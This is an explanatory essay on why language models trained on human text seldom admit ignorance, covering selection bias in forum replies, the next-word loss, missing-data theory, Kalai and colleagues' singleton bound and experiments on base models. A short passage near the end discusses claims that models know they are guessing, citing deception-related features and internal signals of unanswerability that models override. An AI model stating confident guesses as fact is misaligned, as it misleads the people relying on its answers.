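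$$a = \frac{(1-k)\,s_0}{k\,s_1 + (1-k)\,s_0}$$

Suppose that 50 of the thousand people who read the fig question know why the tree drops its fruit, so $k = 0.05$. One in five of them bothers to post ($s_1 = 0.2$), while one in a thousand of the others writes "no idea" ($s_0 = 0.001$). The thread gets 10 answers and, on average, 0.95 admissions. Admissions therefore make up 8.7% of the replies, although 95% of the readers are ignorant. (These rates are invented for the example.)

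The number of admissions per answer is easier to reason about:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{1-k}{k}\times\frac{s_0}{s_1}$$

There are 19 readers who don't know the answer for each one who does, but the one who knows is 200 times as likely to post, so the thread has 19/200, or 0.095, admissions of ignorance per answer. If moderators then delete nine in ten admissions and no answers, the ratio falls to 0.0095, and admissions drop to about 0.9% of the remaining posts.

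If everyone had to reply, 95% of replies would admit ignorance. The share would be the same if every reader, ignorant or not, posted one time in a hundred, because the distortion comes from the difference between the two groups' posting rates.

The share also depends heavily on how hard the question is. The table keeps the same two posting rates and changes only $k$.

| Readers who know | Answers per 1,000 readers | Admissions per 1,000 readers | Admissions as a share of replies | Share after moderators delete nine in ten |
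|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.95 | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.99 | 33% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 83% | 33% |

In the rows from 5% down, the number of admissions hardly changes, but answers become scarce. A model could in principle learn from the text that obscure questions get "no idea" more often. But most threads in the bottom row have no answer, and dataset builders tend to drop such threads.

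### Why next-word training reproduces the recorded share

Developers train a model to minimise its cross-entropy loss. At each word, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. To see what this does to admissions, treat the reply as having only two possible outcomes, an answer or an admission. If the model gives an admission the probability $q$, its average loss is

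$$L(q) = -a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{a}{q} + \frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $a$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = a$. In the fig example, a model that assigns admissions a probability of 8.7% has an average loss of about 0.295. The loss rises to 0.69 at 50% and to 2.74, more than nine times the minimum, at 95%, the true share of ignorant readers. Because training lowers the loss, it moves a model towards the recorded share rather than the true one.

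The result also holds for real replies, which have many words. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its kind (answer or admission) times the probability of its wording given that kind. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss term for the kind of reply still has its minimum at $a$.

*Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024) gives the general rule that, once training has converged, the probability of a word after a given stretch of text should equal the proportion of times that word follows it in the corpus. Its example is "The United", which appears often and with different continuations. A particular question about figs may appear only once, so a model has to rely on what followed similar questions, and its probabilities only approximate the proportions in the corpus. OpenAI's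 researchers point out that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of training data.

### What the recorded text cannot reveal

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing, in terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) defines data as missing at random if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Otherwise they are missing not at random.

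Suppose phone users reply half as often as desktop users because typing on a phone is harder, and that within each group, knowing the answer doesn't affect who posts. The missing replies are then missing at random, and anyone with a log of the devices could correct for them by counting each phone reply twice. On the fig forum, the data are missing not at random, because the missing value is whether a silent reader knows the answer, and knowing the answer is a large part of why people post.

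According to *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026), it is impossible to identify the full distribution in such a case without some assumption about why values are missing. The fig thread shows why. Suppose a researcher has the replies and also a view counter that reads 1,000. The ten answers show that $ks_1 = 0.01$, and the admissions (averaged over many similar threads) show that $(1-k)s_0 = 0.00095$. That makes two equations with three unknowns, and very different forums satisfy both:

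| Readers who know | Chance that a knower posts | Chance that a non-knower posts | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.19% | about 11 |
| 91.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1 |

The bottom row has no selection, so its replies are a fair sample of a forum of fig experts. A model trained on any of the three forums would learn the same 8.7%. The view counter does rule out a few cases. For example, at least 1% of readers must think they know the answer, because ten of the thousand replied.

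Extra assumptions can settle the matter, but *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) notes that some of the usual ones cannot be tested with the observed data alone.

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, solved a problem of this form for eBay. They studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002, after which the buyer and seller could rate each other. Buyers left a rating in 68% of the auctions, and 99% of those ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood proved that if people may report in any way they like, the ratings can't reveal how satisfied traders were, no matter how many rating categories there are.

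They therefore assumed that traders either rate honestly or stay silent. When one party stayed silent, they used the other's rating as a clue, so a seller's complaint hinted at how the sale went for a silent buyer. Each party could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating or none, which gives 16 combinations, and the frequencies of all 16 were enough to determine the unknowns.

By their estimate, 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, 17.4% mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% very dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers posted a rating 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers only 1.7% and very dissatisfied buyers 41%. Multiplying each group's size by its posting rate reproduces a positive share of about 99% among posted ratings, even though nearly a fifth of buyers were dissatisfied.

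The method needs a count of the silent transactions. eBay had this count but didn't publish it, and Dellarocas and Wood urged the company to start. A forum might be able to count its silent readers too, but it has no second party whose reports contain clues about what each silent reader knew.

### Weighting the admissions

Someone who knew the two posting rates could undo the selection by counting each admission $s_1/s_0 = 200$ times. The thread's 0.95 admissions would become 190, against 10 answers, which gives the true share of 95%. The weight works because it cancels the factor $s_0/s_1$ in the odds formula and leaves $(1-k)/k$. A developer could do the same in training by multiplying the loss on admissions by 200, which would move the minimum from 8.7% to 95%. If moderators had also deleted nine in ten of the posted admissions, the weight would have to be 2,000.

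*Monotone Missing Data* (2024) gives the general rule that recovering the full distribution is equivalent to identifying the process that makes values go missing. So the weight has to come from outside the text. Watching ignorant readers until some of them post would be slow, since it takes about 25,000 of them to produce 25 admissions. Rearranging the odds formula suggests a cheaper way:

$$\frac{s_1}{s_0} = \frac{1-a}{a}\times\frac{1-k}{k}$$

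$a$ can be measured from the text, so only $k$, the share of readers who know the answer, has to come from elsewhere. A researcher could quiz a thousand randomly chosen visitors before they see any replies and get a response from all of them. If 5% got it right, sampling error alone would put the weight between about 155 and 280.

That weight would be for one question on one forum, and a single weight for the whole web would be wrong nearly everywhere. Roy and colleagues found a stock phrase expressing ignorance in 3% of Amazon's sports answers. If we treat those answers as the admissions, the right weight there would be about 600 if one buyer in twenty knew the answer, and about 32 if half of them did.

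Weighting also can't restore admissions if the moderators delete every one, because 200 times zero is still zero. If a few survive, a model has to learn how people admit ignorance from a handful of sentences that each count hundreds of times, including any jokes. That is a reason to consider adding new text instead. Even a perfect weight would restore only the readers' 95%, which is not the share of questions that the model itself can't answer.

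### Reporting bias

The fig thread is an example of a pattern that researchers had noticed in text well before chatbots. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. A program that used these word counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

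Their crash figures allow a calculation close to the one needed for the forum. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries, and it is possible only because somebody had counted the crashes.

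Gordon and Van Durme explain the gap partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Breathing goes unmentioned because everyone knows about it. They add that people leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, which better fits the reader who has no idea about figs.

Language models can pick up this bias. For example, "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana", because yellow isn't worth mentioning. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models of the time overestimated very rare events and properties, amplifying the bias in the corpus. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can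 overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

The same doesn't follow for admissions. A large model may well be able to work out from indirect evidence that most people can't explain why figs drop, but the next-word loss still rewards it for predicting the replies people post, and those are mostly answers.

People rarely write what a picture doesn't show. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection from the web, contained a real negation. Models trained on that collection to match pictures with text chose the correct negative caption about 12% of the time on a test with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Larger models and more data barely helped.

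The researchers then asked people to caption 100 photographs. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions contained a negation, and with instructions that asked for one, 52 did. The photographs stayed the same and only the request changed, so this is fairly close to requiring every reader of a thread to reply. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to train a large model on captions of this kind. They tried a small version with counting, which captions also leave out, and extra examples raised a model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%.

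### Replies that affect other replies, and wrong answers

The formula assumes that each reader decides independently whether to post, but people read the existing replies first. Suppose the first answer ends the thread. On average, 0.095 admissions arrive before it, so the share of admissions over many threads is still 8.7%. If the first answer stops only other people who know the answer from posting, each thread ends up with one answer and an average of 0.95 admissions, and the share rises to 49%. If it stops only admissions, because "no idea" looks silly under a good answer, the share falls to 0.9%. The last case seems the most likely, though real threads are probably a mixture.

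Dellarocas and Wood found such effects on eBay. A positive rating from one trader made a satisfied partner more likely to post a rating and a mildly dissatisfied one less likely to. When they included this in their model, the estimated share of satisfied buyers fell only from 81.5% to 78.9%.

The formula also assumes that every answer is right. Suppose that 25 of the 950 readers who don't know the answer believe that they do, perhaps because they think the moon is the cause. They are as confident as the people who know, so we can assume that one in five of them also posts.

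| | Readers | Replies posted | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 50 | 10 | 62.8% |
| Believe a wrong answer | 25 | 5 | 31.4% |
| Know that they don't know | 925 | 0.925 | 5.8% |

Mistaken readers are 2.5% of all readers but write almost a third of the replies. Their replies lower the share of admissions from 8.7% to 5.8%. If everyone had to reply, 92.5% would admit ignorance instead of 95%, because the mistaken readers wouldn't know they had anything to admit.

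Counting each admission 200 times restores the 92.5%, but one answer in three is still wrong. Correcting the wrong answers would require information about which answers are true, such as votes from people who know about figs.

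## Why a full record of human ignorance would still mislead a model

If all thousand readers of the fig thread had to reply, the thread would include everyone who didn't know the answer. But a model that learned to match the replies would say "I don't know" 95% of the time, even though 50 replies in its training data contain the answer.

A complete record can also make a model answer too readily. Suppose a corpus contains a million family-history pages, each written by somebody who knows when the person on it was born. No admissions of ignorance are missing from these pages, because the writers had none to make. A model trained on them learns that a date follows "was born on". If someone then asks when a man was born whose page was not in the corpus, the model produces a date in the same plain style as the family historians.

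Both records describe people accurately, but a person writes an answer or an admission of ignorance based on what that person knows. A useful abstention by a model would depend on what the model has learned, which the people who wrote the text had no way of knowing.

### Learning to answer from people who know

John Schulman, ChatGPT's lead developer according to Berkeley News (*ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*), made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. He was talking about fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example questions with good answers.

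According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts from its corpus, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for using that graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model's graph already contains this fact, the model learns to report facts from its graph. Suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", which was not in the corpus. This answer is also correct, but because it isn't in the graph, the model learns to give answers that its graph doesn't contain.

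Goldberg (2023), a language researcher who wrote up Schulman's argument, describes two possible outcomes in the Han Solo case. The model might memorise the pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it might generalise, as developers want, and learn to make things up. The people who write the examples can't avoid such cases because they don't know which facts the model has.

Schulman predicted that a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has facts that the small model lacks. Goldberg adds that the small model might also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, if ChatGPT had abstained on them. (Later experiments have tested what fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does.)

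The same argument applies to pretraining, as *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out. Behaviour cloning means training a system to do whatever human experts did, and next-word prediction on human text is a case of it. Let $x$ be a piece of text and $h$ something the writer knew that the model can't see, such as a date on a birth certificate. The probability the model learns for the text is an average over the possibilities:

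$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Generating text from $P(x)$ is equivalent to picking an $h$ at random, according to the probability the model assigns to each one, and then writing as a person who had observed it would. So the model in effect picks a date at random and reports it as someone holding the certificate would.

The probabilities on the dates can still be calibrated, even though the post calls this miscalibration. The wording is misleading because people who had seen the date wrote it.

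This can happen even when the writer has no private information. In another of the post's examples, a person and a model face the same sums, and each can use a calculator for a small penalty. The person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses it. A model that copies her will use it just as rarely, even if it is much worse at arithmetic.

### Imitating an expert who can see more

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a student learns from a teacher who has extra information. The students were programs that moved around simulated spaces, but the mathematics also applies to text.

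In one example, an agent stands in front of four doors. The first has a combination lock, and opening it with the right code earns 1 point. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a prize of 2 points, and opening either of the other two loses 2 points. An agent that can't tell where the prize is does best to learn the code and take the certain 1 point. An expert who can see the prize opens that door every time and never touches the lock.

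A student that imitates this expert sees her open each unlocked door equally often, so it learns to open one of them at random. On average it loses two thirds of a point, when it could have gained 1. The locked door represents "I don't know". It is the right choice for anyone who can't see the prize, but the expert never demonstrates it because she never needs it.

In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student can see only a short way. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there. A sensible walker without that knowledge would pick a direction and keep going until an end came into view. The student instead learns to step left or right with equal probability, because the teacher went left in half of the situations that look the same to the student. If the corridor extends 20 squares each way and the student can see one square ahead, the student will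 take 361 steps on average to get within sight of an end, compared with 19 for the sensible walker.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule for such cases:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

$S$ is the whole situation, $f(S)$ is the part the student can see, and $o$ is what it sees this time. Each $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the possible actions. So the student's probability for each action is the average of the teacher's over all situations that look the same to the student.

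To a model that has never seen a person's birthday, a request for it looks the same as requests for other obscure people's birthdays. If 3% of writers answered such requests by admitting they didn't know, the model learns to abstain 3% of the time, when it should abstain every time because it doesn't have the date. Recording more of the writers' ignorance would raise the 3%, but only to the share of writers who didn't know.

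The rule only approximates how real models behave, because it assumes that the student can learn any behaviour that depends on what it sees and that training finds the best one. But Weihs and colleagues found in experiments that a student learned better from a teacher whose view was closer to its own. By that reasoning, the best examples for a language model would come from a writer who knew exactly what the model knows.

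### Facts with no pattern

In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. According to OpenAI, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai was born in the autumn.

A birthday is what Kalai and colleagues call an arbitrary fact, one that no pattern in other facts would help anybody to work out. Their mathematical model of such facts allows for admissions of ignorance, so it can show what more of them would do. It has these parts:

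- A prompt $c$ is a question, such as a request for one person's birthday, and $\mu(c)$ is the probability that this question comes up.
- Each prompt has a set $\mathcal{R}_c$ of possible answers, which for birthdays is 365 dates. One of them, $a_c$, is correct. Chance picks it separately for each prompt, so knowing one person's birthday is no help with another's.
- The answering probability $\alpha_c$ is the chance that a reply to the prompt in the corpus is the correct answer. Otherwise, with probability $1-\alpha_c$, the reply is an abstention, written $\perp$.

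This corpus contains no wrong answers. The correct answer and the abstention both count as valid replies, and the other 364 dates form the error set, $\mathcal{E}_c$. A training program takes $N$ prompt-reply pairs and produces a model.

A prompt is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Kalai and colleagues' Theorem 3 puts a floor under the error rate of whatever model comes out:

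$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to a prompt drawn at random according to $\mu$, and $\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any prompt has. The term with $N$ accounts for the randomness in which pairs ended up in the training data. The inequality holds with probability at least 99%.

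The last symbol, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is based on all the prompt-reply pairs to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$, and it equals the difference between how often the model produces such pairs and how often they occur in the source of the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

### Why one-off answers reveal what is missing

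Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data lets us estimate how often a new example would contain a fact the data lack. The idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose we remove one example at random and check whether the rest of the data contain the same fact. They don't if the fact appeared only once, so the share of such examples is the chance that one more example, given all the others, would have been new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a corpus are of birthdays that appear only once, roughly 20% of the next mentions will be of birthdays the corpus doesn't have.

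Kalai and colleagues had to adapt this estimate to a corpus that includes abstentions. In their proof, they treat every "I don't know" as the same blank item, whichever question it followed, so abstentions can add at most one singleton to the count. The singleton rate then estimates the chance that the next question-and-response pair contains an answer to a question the training data never answered. In these cases, a writer would answer but the model doesn't have the fact.

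The model can't do better than chance on birthdays missing from its training data. Nothing in that data depends on them, so the result would be the same if somebody drew them by lot after training. A calibrated model gives a birthday as often as the writers do, and its guesses at the missing ones are wrong 364 times in 365.

The formal proof uses a yes-or-no task, judging whether a given reply is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate of mistakes it would make on this task. The model can only guess about birthdays missing from its training data, so it is wrong about half the time, and doubling that half gives the full singleton rate.

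### What the floor comes to

The following figures are a calculation from these definitions, not a result that Kalai and colleagues report. Take 100 million training pairs about birthdays, nearly all with different prompts. Since almost no question comes up twice, almost every answer is a singleton, and the singleton rate is simply the share of replies that are answers. The two correction terms are

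$$\frac{2}{364} + \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} \approx 0.0055 + 0.0146 \approx 0.02$$

For a calibrated model $\delta$ is zero, so the floor is the singleton rate minus 0.02.

| Share of replies that are answers | Singleton rate | Floor on the error rate | Highest error rate of the learner in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

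The right-hand column comes from the other half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in the training data. When it hasn't seen the answer to a question, it abstains with probability $1-\alpha_c$ and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate can't be much above the floor, so the floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

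The 93% error rate applies only to questions about one-off facts, nearly all of which the model has never seen. If most questions concerned capital cities, which a corpus mentions repeatedly, the singleton rate would be close to zero and the theorem would give no useful lower bound on the error rate.

### Where the admissions fall

In Kalai and colleagues' model, raising the share of admissions from 5% to 90% lowers the floor on the error rate from 0.93 to 0.08, which would remove about nine tenths of the errors. The selection that removes admissions from the web raises the floor. So their theorem doesn't show that adding abstentions is useless, although they write that including them in an error-free corpus wouldn't resolve most hallucinations.

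It does show how many abstentions the remedy requires if nobody controls which questions get them. Getting down to 0.08 would take nine admissions of ignorance for every answer in the corpus. The calibrated learner would also copy that ratio on questions whose answers it had memorised. Asked for Einstein's birthday, it would abstain nine times in ten if writers had abstained that often on the same question.

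Another example separates the number of admissions from where they appear. In this example, half of the 100 million pairs concern common questions that each appear many times, and the other half concern questions that appear only once. Admissions make up half of all replies in each of three corpora.

| Where the admissions are | Common questions answered | One-off questions answered | Singleton rate | Floor |
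|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All after one-off questions | 100% | 0% | 0 | none |
| All after common questions | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A calibrated model doesn't have to make any errors if the admissions of ignorance are in the right place, but it gets about half of all questions wrong if the same number are in the wrong place.

Real corpora probably resemble the bottom row more than the middle one. The admissions that survive moderation tend to follow popular questions that nobody can answer, such as why medieval painters drew battles with snails. One-off facts often come from sources such as obituaries and town meeting notes, both examples from Kalai and colleagues. Nobody asks a question in an obituary, and its writer knew the date of death, so even a survey that forced every forum reader to reply would not change the obituaries.

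The middle row is also harder to achieve than it looks. The learner in the proof is given $\alpha_c$ for every prompt, including prompts it has never seen. A real model would have to infer from similar questions that a new question is one people can't answer. It could perhaps learn that questions about the birthdays of private individuals get admissions of ignorance, but it would then also abstain on the private individuals whose birthdays it knows. Goldberg makes much the same point about fine-tuning, where a rule such as never answering questions about people is only a weak substitute for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

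### Giving up calibration

The floor constrains only models that stay close to the frequencies in their corpus. According to OpenAI's preprint of the paper, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is very bad at predicting text. In the example with 95% answers, it abstains 100% of the time, while the corpus abstains 5% of the time. $\delta$ is therefore 0.95 and the floor drops below zero, so the theorem doesn't require the model to make any errors.

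A good chatbot would depart from the corpus more selectively, by abstaining only on the questions it can't answer. This is also miscalibration in the theorem's sense, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model to match the corpus, so the departure has to come from a later step.

However, giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied an older and simpler version of the theory, from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version has no prompts or abstentions, and it assumes that every statement in the corpus is true and that every statement outside the corpus is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, they show that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data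 will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true does not always hold. A model that has read that Anna was born in 1980 and that Ben is two years younger can work out that Ben was born around 1982 without having read it. But the assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts, so for those a model has to stick to what it has read or abstain.

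### Testing the singleton result

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the older theory by building training sets with different singleton rates. They began with simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 lines about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A generated line counted as a hallucination if the combination wasn't true. As the singleton rate increased from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

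The theory allows a miscalibrated model's hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of the effects and didn't check its exact numbers.

They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. These models are far smaller and older than the ones behind today's chatbots. Again, training sets with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations.

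Miscalibration could also reduce hallucinations, consistent with the minus sign in front of $\delta$. Using training data with a singleton rate of about 28%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, apparently because it now kept to facts it had learned well. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, but early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%, a timing effect the theory doesn't predict. A model trained this way may also keep generating the repeated facts.

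Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely corroborating the relationship. It is decent evidence that singletons matter, but the training sets contained no admissions of ignorance, so it doesn't show what adding them would do. The test also wasn't entirely independent. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology".

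Kalai and colleagues note that invented citations are an exception. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on a home page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's references. Few titles should be singletons, yet language models have been notorious for making up references. The theorem allows for this because it gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a model poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the singleton rate doesn't account for this class of errors, and a corpus could repeat every fact many times without preventing them.

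### Would a model guess anyway?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler explanation that doesn't mention missing admissions. He compares a model to a pupil who doesn't know who negotiated a land purchase and writes "John Smith", because a one in 10,000 chance of being right is better than none. People rarely do this because they would be embarrassed. A model in training guesses the next word trillions of times. Alexander says that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so the model learns to always guess, and that companies then reduce this habit in post-training.

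The writer of "I went out with my friend Mr. ___" knew the friend's name and would never fill the blank with "I don't know", but a model predicting the next word lacks that information. Most of a corpus is like this, so a model gets an enormous amount of practice at supplying details it can't know. Adding a few more candid forum threads wouldn't change that.

Pretraining penalizes wrong guesses, because the next-word loss rises when a model gives probability to text that doesn't come next. Suppose that nine in ten requests for an obscure person's birthday in the corpus were followed by "I don't know". A model that gave the admission 90% and spread the rest evenly over the dates would have an average loss of about 0.9. One that nearly always guessed a date, and gave the admission only 0.1%, would have a loss of about 6.8. Training would push the second model hard towards the admission, because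 that would be the best guess at the next words.

Alexander assumes that a question is usually followed by an answer, which is true partly because people rarely post admissions of ignorance. If the corpus showed such admissions after hard questions, his account wouldn't hold as it stands. A better version is that a model trained on prediction learns to guess what a writer would say, and in most text the writer knew the subject. This is compatible with the selection explanation, since the shortage of admissions accounts for part of what the model learns to predict.

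He also claims that the model knows it is guessing, citing research in which features related to deception were active during hallucinations. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, provide some support for a weaker claim. In ten post-trained models, they compared the score of the most likely word for starting an answer with that of the most likely word for starting an abstention. For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the comparison favoured answering more strongly on the answerable one about 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, the answer word still scored higher than the abstention word on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

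Nguyen and colleagues traced the scores back through the models and found that parts in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering. Parts in later layers pushed towards abstention, but often too weakly to reverse that preference. A model can therefore carry information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it, though this is not enough to show that it knows it is bluffing.

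Nobody could have answered their unanswerable questions, because either the questions had no definite answer or the accompanying text left out necessary information. A human writer would be stuck on them too, so even ordinary text can teach a model to recognise some of them. A question about an obscure birthday is different, because it looks the same whether or not the date was in the training data.

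## What models trained only on text say when they do not know

Today's chatbots are poor evidence of what text alone teaches a model, because developers have trained them further on when to answer and when to abstain. Base models have had no such training. If ordinary text taught models when to abstain, a base model would write "I don't know" more often after questions it can't answer than after questions it can.

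In the preprint *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Jiuting Chen and colleagues at the company Eaglewood Japan report that they looked for that difference in eight small base models and didn't find it. They conclude that saying "I don't know" doesn't emerge from language modelling alone and needs explicit training.

### A model that has read only Classical Chinese

They built one of the eight models themselves. It has 318 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they trained it on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century. The corpus included histories, Buddhist sutras, medical books and about 345,000 poems, but no Latin letters or Arabic numerals. Testers can therefore be fairly sure that it contained nothing about the internet.

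Chen and colleagues first tested whether the model could tell real history from invented history. They wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented ones and 92 that added something false to a real event. In one prompt about a real event, the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi. In an invented one, an emperor orders a general to conquer the Arab Empire. In a half-invented one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, which he did, and then presents the art of flying.

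For each prompt they measured the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1\ldots w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity converts the average next-token loss into a number of choices. A perplexity of 31 means the model was about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

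| Prompts (92 of each) | Average perplexity | Compared with real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 31.3 | 1 |
| Invented events | 74.7 | 2.39 times |
| Half-invented events | 132.8 | 4.24 times |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups overlap a good deal. By a rough calculation from the averages and spreads, if one invented event and one real event were picked at random, the model would predict the invented one less well about three times in four.

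None of the real prompts appears in full more than once in the corpus, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. But parts of some are more common. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi occurs 40 times, while the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire never occurs. Some of the invented events are also fantastical, such as a star that falls to earth and becomes a giant. So part of the gap may come from the real prompts' familiar phrases and ordinary subjects rather than from knowledge of what happened.

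In the second test, Chen and colleagues asked the model familiar and unfamiliar questions, generated 30 to 50 replies to each, and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases turned up less than half as often for unfamiliar questions (3.5%) as for familiar ones (8.3%), even though the model knew less about them. When they asked whether a cat could be emperor, the model answered "Yes" and went on to discuss filial piety.

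Their explanation is that officials in the old texts often begin a reply to the throne with a courtesy, "this foolish minister does not know", and then give a detailed, confident answer. A model that has learned this pattern will produce it after the kind of question a minister might have heard at court, but it has no such pattern for a question about the internet. This is plausible, and counting how often the model's admissions came just before an answer would help check it.

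The p-value of 0.023 overstates the evidence for a difference between 8.3% and 3.5%. It comes from comparing the two rates at seven checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different times during training. If a few questions happened to favour one set of phrases, they would do so in all seven copies, so the checkpoints are far from independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive. Their list of phrases also includes "some say" and "not necessarily", which a writer can use without admitting ignorance.

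### The English and Japanese models

The other seven models were four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and three sizes of a Japanese model called rinna. Chen and colleagues asked them direct factual questions, generated 30 replies to each and counted expressions such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "perhaps".

| Model | Training text | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
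|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Histories, classics, sutras, poems | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | Web pages linked from Reddit | 2.7% to 5.7% | 3.7% to 4.7% |
| rinna (three sizes) | Wikipedia and other web text | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

GPT-2 hedged about 4% of the time in both conditions. The Japanese models hardly ever did, and their highest rate was 0.7%, or one reply in 150. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the style of encyclopaedias, which rarely hedge. They also gave the largest GPT-2 the unfinished sentence "The population of Mars is approximately", and it answered 6.6 billion people. Someone who has written those words is about to give a number, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems.

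The tests were small, with 30 questions for GPT-2 and 10 for rinna. The largest GPT-2 hedged more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones (4.7% versus 2.7% of the time). This difference could easily be due to chance, but tests this small could just as easily miss a real difference of that size.

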